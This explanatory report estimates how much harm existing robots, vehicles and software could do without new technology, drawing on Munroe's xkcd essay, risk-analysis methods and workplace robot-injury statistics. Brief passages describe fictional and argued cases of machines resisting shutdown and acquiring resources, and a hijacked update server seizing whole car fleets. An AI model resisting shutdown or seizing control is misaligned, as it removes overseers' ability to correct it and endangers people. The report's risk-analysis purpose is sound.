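# The harm existing machines could do to people without any new technology

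## Where does the question come from, and what does it ask?

Robots, vehicles, weapons and software already in use can hurt people, and some of them do so every day. How much harm they could do at worst depends heavily on what new abilities one imagines them having. A narrower version of the question is how much harm the machines that exist on a given date could do if only their instructions, their controllers and the ways they fail could change. In this report, that restriction is called "holding technology fixed".

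Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, put the narrow version of the question to a wide audience in 2012. His series *What If?* gives serious answers to absurd questions, and a reader named Rob Lombino had asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. Munroe's answer, *Robot Apocalypse*, imagines current machines "reprogrammed to blindly attack us using existing technology", with no technical advances. Boing Boing's blog post *howto survive a robot uprising* (1 August 2012) recommended the essay as that week's entry in the series and called Munroe "rather sanguine".

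Munroe says he is not an expert, but he has experience with robots. His first job after college was working on them at NASA. His undergraduate project was on robotic navigation, and as a teenager he took part in FIRST Robotics, a competition for school teams, and worked on homemade underwater vehicles. From this experience he concludes that a robot revolution "would end quickly", since the robots would break down or get stuck against walls. He goes through the machines one kind at a time and finds most of them immobile, blind or few in number. Nuclear weapons are the exception he takes seriously, because people would decide whether to launch them based on information carried by computers.

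Lombino asked how long humanity would last, so Munroe judges whether the machines could win and doesn't estimate how many people would die. He expects cars to kill many people without changing the outcome, which most people would still call a catastrophe. He cites no failure rates and relies on his experience of watching many robots fail, some of which is now out of date. explain xkcd's *1955*, a page of the fan-written guide to his comics, points to a later video of a robot opening a door, which seems to weaken his claim that most robots would never get out of the room.

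The stipulation is also loose. A machine that attacks blindly would not lie, yet the computers in Munroe's nuclear scene lie to the people who turn the launch keys. His one serious exception therefore depends on machines with more cunning than he gave the others. A human intruder could plant the same false message, so the scene may well survive the objection. Still, people easily add plans and purposes to a thought experiment that began without them, a habit most of them picked up from stories about robots.

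### What stories of robot revolt assume

A robot-revolt scenario is a story in which machines acquire a shared will and attack or overthrow humanity. Munroe had in mind the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. In them, a military computer network named Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. The pattern goes back to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Capek that gave English the word "robot". In the play, an island factory supplies the world with artificial workers, until the workers issue a manifesto and kill nearly everyone.

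Such stories usually need a shared will, coordination, bodies that can move, a supply of energy and repairs, and people who can do little to resist.

The will is the hardest part to explain, and Capek's characters disagree about it. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, has secretly altered the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. Helena, the manager's wife, urged him to do it because she hoped that robots a little more like people would not hate humans. Gall thinks this caused the revolt. Busman, who keeps the company's accounts, works out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones and concludes that the alteration didn't matter. He thinks humanity lost because there were so many robots, and the company kept making more because customers kept ordering them.

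People argue over the same point outside fiction. A documentary filmmaker told Smithsonian magazine that intelligent machines would try to avoid being switched off and would develop drives much like ours, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The magazine's earlier article on Munroe's essay, *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse*, suggested the opposite, that a revolt requires robots that want to destroy us and perhaps they won't. Graeme Hirst, a computer scientist quoted in University of Toronto Magazine, considers talk of machine sentience unhelpful and says programming is what matters. Estimating what existing machines could do doesn't require settling this dispute, because Munroe stipulates that the machines are hostile.

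Capek's play gives coordination more attention than one might expect for its date. His robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships before they attack. The factory's managers are reassured when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, but robots are running it, and it carries bales of their manifesto. As a remedy, Domin, the general manager, wants a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that robots from different factories could never understand each other. Helena tells him the plan is repellent, and politically it is, but it contains a sound engineering idea, that identical machines can all go wrong together and varied ones are less likely to.

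The machines in the stories have capable bodies. Capek's robots have human form and dexterity, European governments have trained them as soldiers, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Skynet has walking, flying and driving machines for every terrain. Munroe's essay differs most from fiction in this respect, since the machines he considers are mostly parked, fixed in place or in storage.

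Writers differ more over energy and repair. In Stephen King's short story "Trucks" (1973), driverless lorries besiege a roadside diner and demand, in Morse code on their horns, that the people inside come out and pump fuel. One character proposes waiting until the tanks run dry. Capek's manifesto orders the robots to spare factories, railways, mines and raw materials and then return to work, which suggests some forethought about supplies. But the robots can't make more of themselves without a manuscript that Helena has burned, and Busman reckons that within twenty years there would be none left. Munroe touches on the same difficulty when he distinguishes machines that aim only to destroy us from machines that aim to take over, which would have to survive their own attack.

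Human helplessness is the least consistent of the assumptions. The managers in *R.U.R.* kill five robots by electrifying the garden railing, and this defence works until they lose control of the power station. In the *Terminator* films, the human resistance eventually wins.

### Machines, hazards and intentions

An existing machine is a robot, vehicle, weapon, device or software system already in use at the date of the assessment. The definition is broader than robots because Munroe's survey includes phones and the computers behind the financial system. The lift in an office block and the program that runs a bank's payments both count, but a car that a manufacturer has announced and not yet built does not.

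"Robot" is a narrower term. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or similar parts drive it, and the control system counts as part of the robot. The draft of the next edition keeps the same core wording. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition, but a chatbot does not, and neither do Capek's workers, whom the factory makes out of artificial flesh.

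Automation means using a machine to do a task without a person carrying out each step, as when a thermostat turns on the heating. It often involves no robot. For example, a bank that pays the rent from a customer's account every month has automated the payment. An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. An agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, compare prices, fill in the forms and pay. It has no body, but it can send instructions to physical machines.

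A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a descending garage door or a wrong dose on a hospital screen. Exposure is the number of people within a hazard's reach and how long they stay there. A car at 50 kilometres an hour is much the same hazard on an empty road at three in the morning as it is outside a school at the end of lessons, but far more people are within its reach outside the school. Many alarming claims about machines describe the hazard and leave out the exposure.

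Capability is what a machine can do, and intent is what the machine, its operator or an attacker is trying to do. A delivery van can kill a row of pedestrians, but its driver intends to drop off parcels. A toy robot programmed to attack its owner has almost no capability to do harm. Robot-revolt stories tend to increase both capability and hostility. Munroe's exercise is useful because it assumes maximum hostility while leaving capability unchanged.

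The last term is common-cause failure, the failure of many machines at once because they share software, a network, a supplier or a power source. A power cut across a district, for example, stops every lift, along with the traffic lights and the card readers in shops. Domin's plan to make robots that could not understand one another was a defence against something close to this. Common-cause failure is the closest existing machines come to the coordination in the stories, because they can fail together without any agreement among them.

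### Five routes from machine to injury

Existing machines can harm people by five routes:

- Physical contact: a machine strikes, crushes, falls on or runs over someone.
- Hijacking or unauthorised action: an intruder takes over the controls, or a machine acts outside its instructions.
- Wrong instructions and decisions: a machine works as its makers built it, and its program, its data or its output is mistaken.
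- Loss of service: a machine on which people depend stops.
- Weapons: a machine whose purpose is to injure or kill does so, whether or not its owners meant it to at that moment.

The routes overlap. A hijacked car harms people by hitting them, and a missile fired on a false alarm involves both a weapon and a wrong decision. Separating the routes is still useful because the evidence for each comes from different places and the remedies differ, as a fence around a factory robot doesn't help a hospital that has lost its computers.

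Fiction concentrates on harm from contact and weapons, which an audience can see. Munroe gives loss of service little more than a joke about factory robots that attack people by not assembling things. ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, argues that this emphasis is backwards and calls killer robots "the least of our problems". Its examples are mostly wrong decisions. In the US stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, by the magazine's account, high-frequency trading algorithms wiped a trillion dollars off the market in 36 minutes. Under Australia's "robo-debt" programme, a government agency pursued tens of thousands of people for debts that automated data-matching had wrongly assigned to them. These cases are good evidence that ordinary software already harms people on a large scale, but weaker evidence for the magazine's ranking, because the harm it describes is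 financial and emotional, a different kind of loss from deaths caused by weapons.

A route describes how the harm reaches a person, but not why it started. University of Toronto Magazine describes a program that monitors the weather and controls the floodgates of a dam. The gates might open at the wrong moment by accident, because the programmers overlooked some crucial factor, or through misuse, because an intruder sent the command. In a robot-revolt scenario, the program would open them because it wanted people to drown. The volume of water and the number of people living downstream are the same in all three cases, so an engineer can learn a good deal from past floods about how many people would die without settling anything about the minds of machines.

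The cause does affect when and where the harm happens. An accident opens the gates at an arbitrary hour, but someone who means harm can wait for the night of a festival on the riverbank, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Deliberate harm seems to be what worries Munroe himself. explain xkcd's *1968* describes a comic he published in March 2018, a timeline on which AI first becomes able to control swarms of killer robots and later becomes self-aware and rebels. He marks the period between those events, when people still control the robots, as the part that worries him. In the caption to another comic, xkcd's *Robots*, he likewise advises readers to be nervous about the people with the resources to build robots. This is consistent with his cheerful 2012 essay, which dealt with machines that had hostile instructions and nobody competent directing them.

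In a revolt, every dam, car and drone would also turn on people in the same hour. That timing makes the stories frightening, but it is also the feature that least requires intent. A faulty update to a widely used program can reach a very large number of machines in a morning without anyone intending harm.

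## How can harm be estimated while holding technology fixed?

With a few more rules, Munroe's survey of machines can produce a number that other people can check. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a date, and list the machines in use on that date.
2. Say whether their software may change, and how far.
3. Ask of each kind of machine whether it can perceive people, reach them, injure them, keep running and resist attempts to stop it.
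4. Estimate how many people it would injure within a stated period.
5. Check the estimate against records of the harm such machines have already done.

The list of existing machines needs a cutoff date, because otherwise people can keep adding prototypes they have seen in videos. AI companies use a similar cutoff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's test for whether a harm is "net new". A harm counts as net new only if people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those "available as of 2021".

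Munroe allowed reprogramming, but reprogramming a machine can require an invention. No software can make a car without cameras find pedestrians, though new software could perhaps let a car with eight cameras do so. A reasonable rule is to allow new software only if people already know how to write it and it can run on the machine's existing computers. If the software is left unchanged, the estimate covers accidents. If it can change, the estimate covers hijackings and Munroe's scenario.

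Munroe's essay covers all five questions in the third step without listing them. His parked cars have no way to find anyone, and his factory arms can't reach people who have left the room. The worst harm he can imagine from a phone is that it vibrates off a table onto someone's toes. Military drones can find, reach and kill people, but they soon run out of fuel and missiles. The driver of a moving car can resist, because the steering wheel has a direct mechanical link to the wheels. Some of these answers have changed since 2012, which is another reason to date them. A machine can also fail one of the tests and still hurt people, since a fast-moving car can hit people without detecting them.

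### A formula and two worked examples

The estimate for each kind of machine is a multiplication:

**people injured = machines × share able to act × people exposed per machine × chance of injury per exposed person**

The share of machines able to act includes only those that have power, are in working order and will carry out the harmful instruction. The count of people exposed covers a stated period, such as the first ten minutes. Running time and resistance matter more over longer periods, because batteries run down and people leave or switch the machines off.

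The table applies the formula to an industrial robot behind a fence and to a car in traffic. The numbers are illustrative except the ten million cars, Munroe's estimate of how many are moving on American roads at an average moment. He divides the three trillion miles Americans drive each year by an average speed of 30 miles per hour, and rounds.

| | Fenced factory arm | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
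| Machines | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share able to act | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| People exposed per machine | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Chance of injury per exposed person | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People injured | 300 | 900,000 |

The figure of 0.01 for the arm means that one person is inside the fence for about fifteen minutes in every 24 hours. In this example, the arm is more dangerous than a car to someone standing next to it, but the cars injure 3,000 times as many people because there are a hundred times as many of them and each has 150 times as many people within reach.

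Multiplying averages is reliable only if the factors are independent, and the arm's are not, because technicians normally cut the power before they go through the gate. If they remember nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the arms with someone inside can move, and the estimate falls from 300 to 50.

Accident records provide a partial check on the car estimate. In 2013, American road crashes caused about 2.3 million reported injuries and 32,719 deaths, or one death for every seventy injuries. At that ratio, 900,000 injuries would include about 13,000 deaths. The true figure would probably be higher, since ordinary drivers brake before they hit something and a car under hostile control would not. The estimate also assumes that a hostile program would control three cars in ten, which the records can't confirm. A reader who doubts that share can substitute another. If it is three in a hundred,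 the estimate falls to 90,000 injuries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, builds on that definition and takes AI risk to be the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. Munroe's thought experiment assumes the attack on cars happens, so its result is an estimate of harm rather than risk. If the chance of such an attack were one in a million each year, the expected harm would be about one injury a year. Nobody knows the real chance, so it makes sense to report the size of the harm separately from any guess about its likelihood.

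### Failed parts, bad commands and determined attackers

Engineers' traditional methods for anticipating accidents resemble the formula. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst divides a system into components, works out how each could fail and how often, and combines the results. For the factory arm, the failures might include a gate switch that sticks and a brake that wears out.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, write that this approach assumes the components work independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and don't affect each other through feedback loops. They think these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems but are often false for systems that depend on software.

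One example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded, and the movement made their sensors falsely signal touchdown. The software shut off the engines, as it was meant to do after landing, while the craft was still 40 metres up. In another case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of a ferry set off the device in the cars on board, and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken in either case, so listing the parts that could break would not have predicted either event.

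Their alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a control problem. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what sends commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe and works backwards to find why that might happen.

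A command can be unsafe in four ways. With the factory arm, the controller might not send the stop command when a technician opens the gate. It might send a start command while the technician is inside. The stop command might arrive too late. Or it might end too soon, for instance because the gate has swung shut behind the technician and the controller treats a closed gate as a sign that the cage is empty.

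STPA leaves out probability by design. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and it produces a list of scenarios but doesn't estimate the number of victims. It therefore complements the formula, which can only estimate the harm from scenarios already identified. They also report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. Some of those comparisons come from workshops devoted to STPA, so the claim deserves some caution, but the ferry example is a good argument for it.

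Other researchers want to keep estimating probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an engineering method that estimates the likelihood of chains of events leading to harm. It criticizes current AI assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Putting probabilities in a table at least documents them, though they may be wrong.

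In threat modelling, security analysts start from an attacker rather than a fault. They ask who might attack, what the attacker wants and which steps the attack requires. They separate the steps because a defender can stop the attack by blocking any necessary one. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) draws on two standard schemes, MITRE ATT&CK and the "cyber kill chain", to divide an attack on a computer system into seven steps, then considers how much AI helps with each.

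Threat modelling mostly affects the share of machines able to act. Suppose that all the cars of one make accept software updates from a single server. An intruder who gets into the server may control all of them, but otherwise controls none. A one-in-a-hundred chance of seizing every car gives the same average number of seized cars as certainly seizing one in a hundred. But the first could be a national catastrophe, while the second is closer to a day with unusually many crashes. Estimates for common-cause failures and deliberate attacks should therefore give the worst plausible case as well as the average.

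### Harm beyond what people could do anyway

Anyone with a driving licence can already drive a van into a crowd. An intruder who takes over a van remotely could do the same, but most of that harm was possible before vans were connected to the internet. The connection adds the ability to do it from another country, or with a thousand vans at once. This addition is called marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. The paper also points to a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art.

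Analysts of AI misuse use the idea much as in the van example. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models scenarios for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. The added harm should be stated as an absolute number because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

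The choice of baseline can change the estimate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with only the technology of a given year, such as 2023, with a world that already contains the riskiest models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that some companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each new model may then add little risk compared with the one before, while the total risk keeps rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, in which people come to accept increasingly dangerous models. Fixing the baseline's date partly solves this problem, because every new model is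 then compared with the same technology.

Even with a clear baseline, marginal risk is hard to measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure it with a randomised trial of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

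Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so at face value the models did not improve the completion rate.

Nine successes are too few to show whether the models raised or lowered the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

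Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. It found that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For beginners doing these tasks, the models seem likely to help modestly and unlikely to have a very large effect.

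That conclusion applies to mid-2025. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. The trial also didn't cover obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, and it didn't test experts. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

### Future systems, test conditions and clean records

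People who worry about AI mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet, and this procedure excludes those systems. A low estimate of how many people the machines of 2026 could kill therefore doesn't show that the machines of 2036 couldn't kill many.

A dated estimate gives forecasts a starting point, and anyone can repeat it. Two estimates made five years apart with the same rules would show how much of the growth in potential harm came from new abilities and how much from having more machines. Holding technology fixed also exposes dangers that require no new technology, which people may neglect while they argue about the future.

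The objection is stronger for software than for heavy machinery, because an estimate of what AI systems can do may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. A country takes many years to replace its cars, but OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the Hong trial, and the paper came out about six months after the last session.

It is also hard to say what an existing system can do, because the answer depends on how someone tests it. In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

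The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the second harness, well above its best result under the first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

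It is easy to compare scores without checking that they came from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but a worst-case estimate should use the higher score, because an attacker would use the best set-up available and this one already existed on the date of the test. Even the higher score is only a minimum, because someone may soon find a better way to run the same model. The Hong trial has a related weakness, since 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A score on puzzles with fixed rules is evidence about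 planning and learning, but it does not translate into any of the four numbers in the formula. Someone still has to show that those abilities would help a machine hurt people.

The last objection is that ten years of records will usually not include a disaster that happens once in a century, so checking against them could make a dangerous machine look safe.

Statisticians can say how much comfort a clean record provides. Suppose that an event has a chance *p* of happening in each trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

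*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

By the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit *p* of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/*n*. The approximation works when *p* is small, because ln(1 − *p*) is then close to −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without any deaths. After 300 such operations, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred.

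*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill at most 1.09 people per 100 million miles. That rate is close to the death rate for ordinary American driving. The calculation follows the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. The RAND report itself, *Driving to Safety* by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

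Whether a machine's record shows harm also depends on how hard anyone looked for it. A manufacturer that never asks its customers about injuries may have none on record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a count of zero disasters with everything else they know, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". For machines, that might include near misses, tests of individual parts and the history of similar designs. This is sensible advice, but the extra knowledge can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within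 two weeks in 2013.

It is better to multiply the best estimates of the formula's factors and give the worst case separately. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper 95% limits compounds their pessimism, so the product is more extreme than the 95% label suggests.

The independence of trials matters most for machines that share software. If 100,000 of them run the same program for a day without trouble, that is closer to one successful trial than to 100,000 as evidence about faulty updates, because a bad update would have hit them all together. Suppose the maker has sent out an update every day for a thousand days without a disaster. By the rule of three, the chance of disaster could still be as high as three in a thousand per update, or about one disaster a year.

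## How many people do robots and driverless cars injure and kill?

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, became the first person known to have been killed by a workplace robot. The plant stored its castings on tall racks, and one-ton wheeled carts with mechanical arms fetched them. When the system began to give wrong stock readings, Williams climbed to the third level of the racks "to investigate a malfunction", as the Michigan appeals judge J.B. Sullivan later wrote. One of the carts struck him from behind. According to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the robot went on working and nobody found him for half an hour.

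In July 1981, a robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the barrier to check the robot. He then seems to have switched it on by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. Officials did not disclose the death until December. Newspapers have often called Urada the first person killed by a robot, but Williams died more than two years earlier.

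Each robot was making an ordinary movement when it killed someone who had come to deal with a fault. Later studies have found the same circumstances many times.

### Deaths at work

Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research institute, found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year, in a national census of fatal work injuries. The census draws on death certificates, news reports and official investigations. It has no code for robots, so he searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

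Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths. In 32, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. The others include less obvious cases, because Layne's definition also covers a worker who falls while repairing a robot.

Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years. Over roughly the same time, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but Layne did not calculate a rate, and the worldwide figure is a poor measure of how many robots American factories had.

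An earlier count was higher, though it covered a shorter period. NIOSH (2017) announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. They too had searched the census by keyword, according to *OSHA in the age of robotics*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN. The most likely explanation for the difference is Layne's second step, in which he rejected cases where, for example, the description mentioned a robot as part of someone's regular job but the person died in some other way.

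The accident database of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, can include deaths under the keyword "Robot" that robots did not cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for that keyword lists a worker who died in February 2024 when a robot arm crushed their chest, but also one who died of natural causes in April 2023.

Layne thinks his total is probably too low, because some descriptions were short and he didn't search for terms such as "manipulator". NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* says investigators in Washington state still look for robot injuries by keyword, and it calls for a standard classification. The true number for Layne's period may be somewhat above 41, but both counts come to fewer than three deaths a year nationwide.

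The slide presentation *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) cites Layne's count as evidence that traditional robots have "a good safety record". The number of deaths is small, but we can't judge the record without knowing how much people were exposed to robots, which Layne's data do not show. The count also ends in 2017, and only seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots, which have since become much more common in warehouses.

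### Injuries at work

Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report any work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

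OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* gives a total of 70,206 reports from all causes for 2015–2021, one year less than the robot count covers. If 2022 resembled 2021, when employers sent in 8,703 reports, the total through 2022 would be about 79,000, and robots would account for roughly one severe injury in a thousand. The comparison is fair in that both counts rely on the same federal reporting system, which covers about half the American workforce. But OSHA warns that employers significantly underreport, and nobody knows whether they are more or less likely to report robot accidents than other accidents.

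Older kinds of machinery hurt far more people. In the same seven years, 12,930 of the reports involved someone getting caught in running equipment, such as a conveyor belt.

Compensation claims also include minor injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of the state's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Their keyword search found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each one and found that only 1,076, fewer than half, involved a robot. This low share makes the explanation for the 61 and the 41 more believable.

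Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical treatment or missed no more than a week of work, and the median cost was $532. However, one claim was for a death, and six involved permanent total disability, meaning the worker could never return to any job. The six disability claims made up about half of the total cost.

A "robot-related" claim does not always involve a robot hitting someone. Nearly a third of the Ohio claims involved a fall, slip or trip, or overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

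Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. But they did not count the robots or the people working near them, and a shrinking factory workforce would also have reduced claims. The data end in 2020, when the pandemic closed many workplaces and severe injury reports to OSHA fell by 20%.

The Ohio records probably miss some serious accidents. Layne found six robot deaths in the state in 1992–2017, while the insurer's records for 2001–2020 include one. The periods overlap only partly, but the insurer's records may also leave out accidents at large companies, because companies that can show they are financially sound are allowed to insure themselves. At least 29 of the 41 deaths Layne found in total happened at employers with 100 or more workers.

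South Korea has a larger set of serious cases. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators. The robot trapped or crushed part of the person's body in 191 of them, and 134 were collisions. Injuries were most often to the hands and fingers (31%), followed by the head or face (24%). Lee, Shin and Lim report that Korea's annual number is more than twice that of other OECD countries, but they do not adjust for the number of robots, and Korean factories use an unusually large number for the size of their workforce.

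| Study | Place and period | What it counts | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States (federal OSHA), 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 10 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio (public insurer), 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 54 |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 | 34 |

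The studies in the table use different thresholds for what counts as an injury and have different gaps in coverage. The table therefore doesn't show that robots in Ohio are more dangerous than robots in Korea, or that the United States has ten severe robot injuries a year.

### Why repairs and restarts are dangerous

A fence keeps people away from a robot during normal production, so much of their exposure to it comes when something goes wrong. At least 24 of Layne's 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description gave the type of work, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for the cause of a fault. In Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance. Another 46% happened during operation, but Lee and colleagues say these also involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

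A robot that has stopped moving may still have power and start again when it receives a signal from a sensor or another machine. A person clearing a jam can trigger that signal by accident. Layne describes a worker who accidentally tripped a light sensor and was struck by a robotic platform. Another worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine automatically began its next cycle. A third was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed them. In each case, the repair put the person in the robot's path, and sometimes it also removed what was holding the robot still.

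Somebody outside can also restart a robot. This seems to have happened on 21 September 2026 at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, owned by a subsidiary of Ottogi. According to the police account in Seoul Shinmun, a packing robot stopped working and two men went underneath to inspect it. The first to come out thought his colleague had left too, and restarted it. The robot arm crushed the second man, a contract worker in his forties, who died four days later. *Worker dies in crushing accident at Ottogi subsidiary's factory*, a report by Nam for the news agency Newspim, gives a similar account from the company's own filing, according to which the fault arose during a test of stacking pallets for export.

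The standard precaution is lockout. Everyone who enters the robot's area first cuts the power at its source and puts a personal padlock on the switch, usually with a name tag. Nobody can restore the power until each person has come out and removed their lock. With lockout at Goseong, the first man out would have removed his padlock and found the other still there. But the labour ministry found no lockout or tagging at the scene, according to Choi (2026) in *Crushing accident at Ottogi affiliate*, a report for the broadcaster KNN. The ministry also found that the dead man normally drove a forklift, and investigators are still looking into how he came to be inspecting a robot.

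Locking off a machine's power before working on it is an old precaution, but people still skip it. Lockout takes time while the production line stands idle, and some faults are hard to find with the power off. A worker who has cleared the same jam a hundred times without injury also comes to believe, wrongly, that clearing it with the power on is safe.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as going into a dangerous area. That classification is accurate but incomplete, because it can leave out why the behaviour made sense at the time. If a robot jams every hour, for example, people have a regular reason to reach inside it. The forklift driver at Goseong may well have behaved unsafely, but somebody had designed a system that let one person restart the robot without being able to tell whether another was underneath it.

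### Surgical robots

A surgical robot touches a patient's organs throughout the operation. In the common designs, a surgeon controls the robot from a console, and its instruments copy the surgeon's movements inside the patient.

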